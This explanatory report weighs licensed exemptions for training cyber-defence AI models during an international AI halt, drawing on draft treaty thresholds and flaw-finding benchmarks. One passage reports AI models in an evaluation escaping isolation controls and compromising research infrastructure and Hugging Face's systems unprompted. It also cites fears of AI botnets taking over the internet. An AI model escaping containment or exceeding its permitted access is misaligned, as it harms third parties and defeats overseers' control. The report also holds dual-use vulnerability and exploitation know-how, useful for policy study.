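# Licensed exemptions for defensive cyber training during an international AI halt

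## What would a halt forbid, and what would the exemption allow?

Some researchers and AI company leaders want governments to slow or stop the training of the most powerful AI models. The strictest proposals call for a halt, an international agreement that forbids training above a set size or capability. No halt is in force as of December 2026.

AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, and a halt would deny software maintainers the still better models they could use to repair those flaws before attackers get in. Governments that wanted to stop AI development in general but keep this benefit could provide for a licensed exemption, which is permission, given in advance and under conditions, for a training run that the halt would otherwise forbid. The laboratory, company or agency that received it would be the licensee.

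### The basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers. In the first large training run, called pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Any later training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of calculations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The counts are enormous. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

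A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Suppose a program copies incoming data into a fixed space in memory without checking the data's length. An attacker can send too much data, overwrite the neighbouring memory and make the machine run their own instructions. An exploit is the code or steps that do this. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, here by adding the missing check.

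### Why cyber skill has become an argument for a halt

On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, published results from its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network for practising attacks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security controls than its earlier range, and that the designers had planted no route into it. No model had completed the earlier range, which imitated a small and weakly defended company, until April.

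OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the new network without human help in all 12 of its attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

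The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company's network. It is better evidence of how fast models are improving at cyberattacks, since an earlier model from the same developer could not solve the test network at all. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

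AI models acting on their own are a worry, as well as human attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, describes an incident during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. Models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives this incident as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason is that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors.

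The incident also matters for an exemption because it began in a test of cyber skill, and a licensee would have to run the same kind of test to learn whether its training had worked.

### The limits in a draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of a treaty for a halt, with commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft is aimed mainly at artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues say a halt would also reduce dangers that humanity could probably survive, including cyberattacks.

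The paper describes limits on what a model can do as preferable. But no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the paper proposes limits on the amount of computing instead. It sets three thresholds, all described as best guesses that would need further study.

The draft bans all training above its highest threshold, 10^24 FLOP. That is less than the approximately 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The limit is deliberately low because better methods make models trained with the same amount of computing more capable over time. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year.

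A separate ban with a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training and is meant to address models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't recall those models or prevent people from running them, but it can try to prevent large modifications to them. The paper also lists more efficient use of "fine-tuning", another word for post-training, among the developments that would seriously endanger the agreement.

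A developer may train freely below the third threshold, 10^22 FLOP, but needs advance approval for any run above it, which inspectors may monitor.

| Size of the run | First training of a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval | Banned without a special exemption |
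| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned without a special exemption | Banned without a special exemption |

The draft counts a run's FLOP as either the total number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and low-precision calculations take fewer resources. The rule prevents a developer from making a run look smaller by switching to lower precision.

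The limits apply to training, and Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using current AI. Defenders and attackers alike could go on running the models they have, write better instructions for them and build software tools around them. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model that could do catastrophic harm already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. They wrote that in November 2025, a year before the two Astra models broke into the British test network. Breaking into a simulated network is far from causing a catastrophe, but a halt that began today would leave much stronger attacking tools in circulation than one that began when they published their draft.

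### A run of 3×10^23 FLOP

A developer might ask to further train a model that it first trained before the halt. The training would use 3×10^23 FLOP and teach the model to find software flaws so that maintainers can patch them.

That is three times the limit for post-training, so the draft forbids it. It is also less than a third of the limit for new models, so the developer could apply for ordinary approval to train a new model from scratch with the same amount of computing. The stricter limit on post-training fits what the draft is meant to prevent, because a new model of that size would start with no abilities, whereas the old one may already have had a hundred times as much training. The difference is unhelpful for the developer, because the old model's general skill with code makes the extra training worth doing.

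Relabeling the run wouldn't help the developer, because Article II counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, even if the developer calls it a continuation of pre-training. Splitting the run is more likely to work, because Articles II and IV have no explicit rule for adding together successive runs on one model. The developer might propose four runs of 7.5×10^22 FLOP, each below the ban's threshold. But each run would still be large enough to need approval, and inspectors who saw the second application could refuse it. Negotiators would do better to write a cumulative limit into the text.

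The developer would also struggle to do the work secretly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, the flaw-finding run would take about seven months. A thousand H100s working equally efficiently could finish it in three and a half days, but the draft requires any cluster bigger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

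### The clause that could permit it

Article IV(4) is the part of the draft closest to a licensed exemption. It lets the Coalition Technical Body, the international staff who would run the agreement from day to day, authorise "carveouts". The clause lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities "deemed safe by the ...", who heads that body. A carveout may either allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

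Cyber defence is not on the list. The list is open-ended, so the Director-General could add it, but the test is whether the activity is safe, and usefulness alone is not enough. Training a model to find software flaws might give more help to someone attacking a hospital than training one to steer a car. OpenAI acknowledges that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities can also help malicious actors exploit them. To approve a cyber-defence training run, the Director-General would have to believe that the conditions on it were enough to make it safe.

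The second difficulty with the wording looks like an oversight. Article IV(4) mentions the 10^24 limit but not the separate limit on post-training. At 3×10^23 FLOP, the developer's run falls in the range where a carve-out can create a presumption of approval, but it also breaks the post-training limit, which the clause doesn't expressly lift. A strict lawyer could conclude that no carve-out is available for it. The more natural reading is that a body with the power to authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP can also authorise smaller ones. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter and informal guide to the draft, supports this reading because it describes the power simply as one to authorise certain kinds of specialised training runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. A real treaty should settle the point in its text, because the most likely cyber licence request is to train an existing model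 further.

Even with the Director-General's support, the training run could be vetoed by the United States or China. They are the first members of the Executive Council, which sits above the technical body, and each can veto that body's decisions. An American company that wanted to train a model to find software flaws would therefore need China not to veto the run, and a Chinese company would need the same from the United States. Both governments have intelligence services with an interest in unpatched software, so a veto is more likely here than for a medical model.

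The one faster route is Article III, under which the Director-General may change the FLOP thresholds immediately where "inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts for thirty days unless the Council approves it for longer. This power was probably meant for emergencies in which a limit has to come down, but the wording would also let it go up. During a wave of AI-driven attacks, a Director-General could in principle raise the post-training limit for a month, which is ample time for a run that needs three and a half days on a thousand chips. Inspectors from both countries would still have to approve the run, and the higher limit would apply to everyone, whereas a licence would cover only one named run.

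The permission the clause would grant is also limited. It covers training but does not specify who may use the finished model or who should be told about the flaws it finds. In runs above 10^22 FLOP, the licensee may use only techniques on an approved list.

### What happens without a licence

Under the draft, an honest defensive purpose would not count in a developer's favour if it went ahead without authorisation. Article II provides that AI development which breaks the training limits without the technical body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

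The assumption spares inspectors the nearly impossible job of determining why a training run was ordered. They can measure how much computing it used, but the people running a secret superintelligence project would surely claim it was harmless. However, the assumption also puts a security laboratory with an expired licence in the same category as the project that the treaty exists to prevent. According to MIRI, states with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could respond with trade restrictions and visa bans or, in the extreme case, targeted cyber or military action. The accused party would have five days to respond to an inquiry, but Article II has no provision for rebutting the assumption by proving a defensive aim.

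A licence would thus exempt the developer's 3×10^23 FLOP run from both the ban and the assumption about superintelligence. The developer would need the licence before training started.

### Slower alternatives to a full stop

Other proposals would leave more room for training, and some would leave little need for an exemption. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of what it thinks governments should do. Under this recommendation, which the group calls Plan A, the United States and China would act together to delay superintelligence until 2040.

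In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that Plan A begins with countries publicly declaring their computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stopping all new training runs. Training resumes after a long negotiation, and from then on the leading companies must publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the next stage. Companies train new models in monitored data centres under a ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop again, once models are about as able as the best human minds, and use those models to work on making AI safe.

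The group argues against a longer stop on the grounds that treaties don't last. If a halt collapsed after some years, the race would start again, perhaps in worse conditions, and a secret project would have had those years to make progress. But the group also says that people should prefer a full stop, which it calls Plan S, if they expect the deal to be stable and see little safety benefit in training stronger models early on. The MIRI draft, which might stay in force for decades, is much closer to Plan S.

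Under Plan A, whether the flaw-finding run was forbidden would depend on when it took place. During the opening pause, governments would probably rely on a check that chips are only running existing models. Such a check is attractive because any training is a violation, and even one licensed run would complicate it. Once training resumed, the run's size would matter less than the resulting model's ability. The two governments would have to decide whether a model with exceptional cyber skill but ordinary ability elsewhere exceeded the ceiling.

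Amodei's proposal is looser still. He calls it pacing, and writes that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators, working inside each company with employee-like access, to confirm that they have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states as far as they could verify compliance.

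Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop more bluntly, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He also expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The laws he proposes would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under rules like these, the developer would probably not need an exemption for its 3×10^23 FLOP, but it would need to satisfy the evaluators and might have to wait.

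## What would defenders gain from continued training?

The MIRI draft would let defenders keep using existing models, so the only benefit of a licensed exemption would be what further training adds. Supporters of an exemption can argue that attackers may keep improving, that programmers keep writing new code, and that stronger models find flaws that weaker ones miss.

The attackers of concern are those who aren't bound by the agreement or who break it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments expect China to match the best American models in cyber skill in less than a year, if it hasn't already. China would be a founding member under the MIRI draft, so its laboratories would have to stop too. States outside the agreement would not have to stop, and criminals could use any model they could download or steal.

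New code is a weaker argument for continued training than it looks, because defenders could keep checking it with old models during a halt. The checking itself is necessary. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains that bulk scans can't keep pace with changes to the Chrome browser's code. Chrome's security team therefore has AI tools check changes as developers submit them, and in May 2026 these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities more than 10 percent of the time, and OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) links AI coding tools to a growing backlog of security work. But defenders would need new training for this work only if the new code contained flaws that the old models couldn't detect.

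Most of the case therefore depends on how much more a stronger model finds.

### What AI systems have found so far

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and the finalists' systems had to find and patch them without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws in the final, across 28 projects. The systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. The round cost $359,000 in computing and model fees, or about $152 for each successful task.

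DARPA's press release gives higher rates, 86% found and 68% patched, apparently because it divides by 63, the number of challenges reported in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. But the final used different code, and the teams had spent the year improving their systems, so newer models can't explain all of the increase.

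The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of these, all in Java programs and none in C. DARPA then paid the finalists to keep looking, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for software flaws, has shown how finding a flaw can stop an attack. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing to exploit a flaw but couldn't identify it. Big Sleep found it in the database software SQLite, a memory flaw that, according to Techzine, years of testing and manual inspection had missed. Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly prevented the exploitation of a vulnerability.

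Under a halt, defenders would also keep AI tools of the kind that found flaws in some of the world's most carefully examined code before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. An AI system built by the company AISLE found all twelve of the previously unknown flaws fixed in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE had also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received official 2025 identifiers, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026).

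### Newer models on the same code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so skilled at cyberattacks that the company initially gave access only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used the model to search for software vulnerabilities. They placed it in an isolated environment with a program's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and run experiments. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

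A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that automated tests and human reviewers had missed. That flaw's age suggests it was hard to find, but Carlini and colleagues rate it as less than critical because an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from it.

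In the report's fairest comparison between models, Mythos Preview found a little more than twice as many crashes as either of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and much worse ones. Each model had one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash it could cause at each one on a five-step scale. The earlier models each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two mildest steps and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the two mildest steps and a handful on the next two. It also took complete control of ten programs, a result that would interest attackers at least as much as defenders.

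Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, as saying that Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in version 148, while Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in version 150, a twelvefold increase. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as highly severe.

Some of that increase came from better use of the models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and the team's improved "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and tests what it reports. The team built its own harness after fixing the first flaws that Anthropic sent, and was already using it with Opus 4.6 to find many unknown vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview arrived. Google's Chrome team also improved its harness, adding a record of past bugs, a second agent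 to criticise the first one's findings, and repeated scans. Chrome's next two releases fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 combined, though Google doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of newer models. A halt would stop the development of newer models but not improvements to the harnesses.

There are two other reasons not to use the Mythos results to predict what a licensed run would achieve. First, Anthropic didn't specifically train Mythos Preview to find flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which are what a halt is meant to prevent. The invented developer would use its 3×10^23 FLOP only to train for flaw-finding, and the Mythos comparison can't predict how much that would improve an older model. Second, the baseline is uncertain. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing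 Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The test on 7,000 entry points compared only Anthropic's models, so it can't settle that dispute. An inspectorate should ask what a new model would add to the best existing one from any developer.

### The queue for repairs

Finding a flaw does little for defenders until somebody fixes it. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three security leaders interviewed in March 2026 warned that AI was finding bugs faster than people could repair them. They were Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Armadin, Morgan Adamski, formerly of US Cyber Command, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several technology companies. Mandia expected "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". Stamos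 said that AI developers already had thousands of bugs that they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. He also thought each new generation of models might reveal hundreds more in the same basic software. That is an argument for continued training, but those discoveries would also add to the backlog.

More recent figures show how far patching lags behind discovery. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave partners early access to Mythos Preview, counted more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities found by 22 May. It said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

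Anthropic partly blamed timing, because many of the reports were still new. More than five months later the backlog remained. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) published these totals for all its models and all levels of severity:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
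| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of what Anthropic had reported to them. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic can miss fixes that projects release quietly. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix.

The independent audit *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found Anthropic's patch records unreliable. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger showed 202. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Either total is less than 2% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed at the time, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that the queue is long.

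Much of the delay comes before anyone writes a patch. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he describes the reports he now receives as "easy to generate, hard to process". They rarely include fixes, and several people running the same tools send in the same bug. Assessing one takes hours or days, and the better reports take longer. Once he and his colleagues confirm a vulnerability, the fix is usually quick.

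There is further delay after a patch is written. A fix to open-source code is public as soon as it is made, so attackers can work out the flaw it removes. Google says that a Chrome fix typically takes weeks to reach most users, who must then restart the browser. Rushing also causes problems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs, and a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations suggested that rushed patches were breaking things.

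Well-staffed organisations cope better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model less capable than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

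### The arithmetic of a better model

Let F_old be the number of real flaws an existing model finds in some period, F_new the number a further-trained model would find, and R the number that maintainers can repair. They can't repair more flaws than they know about or more than they have time for, so the number they repair is the smaller of F and R. The benefit of the new training is the difference:

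gain = min(F_new, R) − min(F_old, R)

Suppose the old model finds 600 flaws and the new one 800.

| Repair capacity (R) | Repairs with old model | Repairs with new model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 700 | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| 900 | 600 | 800 | 200 |

At a capacity of 300, maintainers can't deal with everything the old model finds, so the new model only lengthens the queue. At 700, they can deal with 100 more than the old model finds. They need a capacity of at least 800 to deal with everything the new model finds.

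Firefox is like the bottom row. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found, and many others, so its repair capacity wasn't the limit. The increase from 22 flaws to 271 led to 249 more repairs, although it was partly due to a better harness. Many of the open-source projects in Anthropic's programme are closer to the top row.

Adding all these projects together can hide a real gain. Suppose one project can repair 500 flaws, and the old model finds 100 there while the new one finds 300. Another project can repair only 100, and the models find 900 and 1,200. Calculated separately, the gains are 200 and 0. Combined, the projects can repair 600 flaws, and the old model already finds 1,000, so the formula gives a gain of zero. The combined figure is misleading because one project's engineers can't simply be counted as spare capacity for another, as with Mozilla's engineers and curl. A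 developer applying for a licence should have to name the software it would scan and show that the people responsible for that software could handle the results.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all flaws as equal. Suppose maintainers can repair 300 flaws. The old model finds 600, of which 200 are serious, and the new model finds 800, of which 300 are serious. If maintainers fix the worst flaws first, they will repair 200 serious flaws with the old model and 300 with the new one, although the total repaired stays at 300. A stronger model might therefore be worth having even when many flaws are already waiting for repair.

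This works only if somebody can tell which flaws are serious, and the evidence on that is mixed. Carlini and colleagues found that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. Garrity compared the model's ratings with the maintainers' and found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the findings as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 percent that high. Maintainers know best how people use their software, so their ratings deserve more weight. If nearly every report is marked urgent, maintainers still have to spend hours on each one to find the worst flaws.

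Repair capacity can also change. In the example above, where R is 300, finding 800 flaws instead of 600 doesn't increase repairs, but raising R to 500 allows 200 more of the original 600 flaws to be repaired. A developer whose model could sort reports and write reliable patches might therefore help defenders more than one whose model only found flaws.

Popa and Flynn (2025) introduced CodeMender, a Google agent that repairs vulnerabilities automatically. For most Chrome vulnerabilities, language models now draft candidate fixes, other agents criticise them and write tests, and a human developer reviews the result. Google says that automated test-writing can save weeks of a developer's time. But Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, discusses research in which about half of AI-written patches failed. A failed patch wastes a reviewer's time or, if nobody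 notices the failure, leaves users exposed while they believe they are safe. This failure rate is a better argument for further training than the number of undiscovered flaws, because existing models lack reliability.

A licence could also become more valuable over time, which matters particularly for a halt that might last decades. Suppose maintainers start with a backlog of 600 flaws and repair 300 a year, while the old model finds 100 more each year in new code. The backlog would be gone after three years, and maintainers would then have the capacity to repair 200 more flaws a year than the old model finds. A licence that was worth nothing in the first year could therefore be valuable in the fourth. Better harnesses and repeated scans would delay that point by helping the old model find more flaws.

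### The window of exposure

Scher and colleagues conclude that society couldn't simply build defences and adapt to more powerful AI. They accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems. Before then, they expect a period when AI can carry out attacks but hasn't yet hardened everything that needs protection. Carlini and colleagues expect much the same sequence but are more hopeful about the outcome. They think powerful models will favour defenders in the long run but could favour attackers in the short term if developers release them carelessly.

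Supporters of an exemption can draw the opposite conclusion from this argument. If models capable of serious attacks already exist when a halt begins, stopping all training would leave defenders vulnerable with only the tools they have. Better tools might shorten that period of vulnerability. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it gave defenders Mythos Preview before the public. It expected many other companies to build equally capable models soon and wanted the most important software repaired first.

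The reply is sound, but it depends on what keeps the window open. If the delay comes from assessing reports, testing patches and getting users to install them, a model might shorten it by speeding up those steps, but not by finding more flaws.

The gain also depends on which models attackers can use. If the halt holds and attackers have only old models too, the flaws most likely to hurt people are those that old models can find, and many of these are already in the queue. Flaws that only a newly trained model can find are then comparatively safe to leave alone, but they become urgent if a state outside the agreement keeps training. The defensive case for a licence therefore grows stronger as the halt becomes less effective.

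A licensed run could also create a new window for attack. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos Preview. If a thief copied the developer's finished model before maintainers had patched all the flaws it found, the thief could use it to rediscover the unpatched ones.

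## Can a model learn to find flaws without learning to exploit them?

If a developer could teach a model to find and repair flaws without teaching it to write exploits, a stolen copy would do less harm, because the thief would still have to turn the flaws it found into working attacks. A licence would then be easier to justify. The usual objection is that attack and defence need the same capability.

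### From reading code to testing a patch

The search for a flaw begins with reading code. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rate each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, while one that takes in raw data from the internet might get a 5. The model then looked for possible flaws, starting with the highest-rated files.

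Many suspected flaws aren't real, so the model has to trigger a flaw to confirm it. If a program lacks a length check, for example, the model would send it too much data. Security researchers call an input that triggers a flaw a proof of concept. For memory flaws, they usually add a tool called a sanitizer, which stops the program and reports an error when it misuses memory. This makes false alarms rare. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

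Somebody must then judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch and test it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that searches the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for flaws, checks that they are real, assesses whether an attacker could exploit them and writes patches. One run cost $1.2 million and produced patches for 948 flaws that could give a machine's ordinary users powers they shouldn't have. OpenAI describes it as a system for discovery, exploitation and patching, so even this defensive project involves skill at attacking.

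| Step | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Read code and suspect a flaw | Shows where to investigate | The same |
| Trigger the flaw | Proves that it is real | Provides the start of an exploit, or all of it |
| Judge its severity | Sets the order of repairs | Helps to choose targets |
| Write a patch | Removes the flaw | Little, until the patch is public |
| Test the patch | Catches bad repairs | Finds ways around other people's patches |

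The second step provides more of an exploit for some flaws than for others. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) describes a flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, that let one user delete another's project because the code never checked who was allowed to do so. A tester confirms the flaw by deleting another user's project on a private copy of the service, and an attacker would do the same thing on the real one.

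The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is similar, because the input that confirms the flaw also causes the harm, which is a crash. Triggering the old FFmpeg flaw only puts a few bytes in the wrong part of memory, so an attacker would still have much more to do.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides that further work into a ladder of 16 steps. It tests models on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The lowest steps are reaching the flawed code and triggering the flaw. Above them, an attacker gains limited control of memory inside V8, extends that control past V8's protective barrier and finally runs code of their own choosing. A defender who only wants to know whether a flaw is real can stop after triggering it.

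A model that can find flaws but not exploit them would be worse at judging how severe they are. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that two of Anthropic's partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, saw Mythos Preview combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. Epoch AI also attributes the model's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, which it can use to check its own findings. Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so a model without that skill would be less useful to them.

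### What training would reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A developer training a model to trigger flaws could take that score almost directly from *CyberGym* (2025), a test built from 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and must write an input that triggers it. The input passes if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one.

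*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that an input can pass this check by triggering a different defect from the one in the description. This is a problem for measuring models but matters less for training them to find flaws, since any real defect is worth finding.

Good patches are harder to score. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, call offensive success "self-certifying", because a working exploit is its own proof. A patch that blocks one attack may leave a variant open, or may work only because it disables the feature. They therefore score a patch with two checks:

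R = S × F

S is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits for the flaws in question, and F is 1 if the program's normal functions still work. Each is 0 if its condition fails. A patch that closes the hole by switching off file downloads has S = 1 and F = 0, so it earns nothing.

Calculating S requires an exploit. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote exploits for every task and ran them in the grading software. The model being trained wouldn't have to write or see them. A developer could therefore reward patches alone, but would need a large private collection of exploits to do so.

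But reinforcement learning can also strengthen steps that the reward doesn't directly measure. Suppose a model's patches pass 50 percent of the time when it only reads the code before writing them, and 70 percent when it first attacks its own patch to look for gaps. Training would then favour writing attacks. The developer could prevent the model from running programs during training, but would give up some of the improvement in its patches.

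### What separate tests have found

Zhang and colleagues tested eight AI agents on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. Companies had paid between $10 and $30,485 for reports of these flaws. The agents had to find a flaw without hints, exploit one given its full report, and patch one given its details. The finding task also required a working exploit, so it didn't measure finding alone. The table gives success rates within three attempts for two models, each with two sets of tools.

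| Model and tools | Find | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 with Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI o3 with the researchers' tools | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the researchers' tools | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored better on patching than on exploits in one row, but the order reversed in the next, where it had different tools. The second run also used the model's "thinking" mode, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that scores well on patching and badly on exploits may have the wrong tools for attack, and someone who stole the model could replace them.

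*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separated patching flaws from finding them. It used 920 known flaws from 139 projects. In one setting, the agent received an input that crashed the program, along with the crash report, and only had to write the patch. In the other, it received just the code and had to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes and, except in the last row of the table below, $10.

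| Model | Patch, given the crash | Find and trigger | Find, trigger and patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% |

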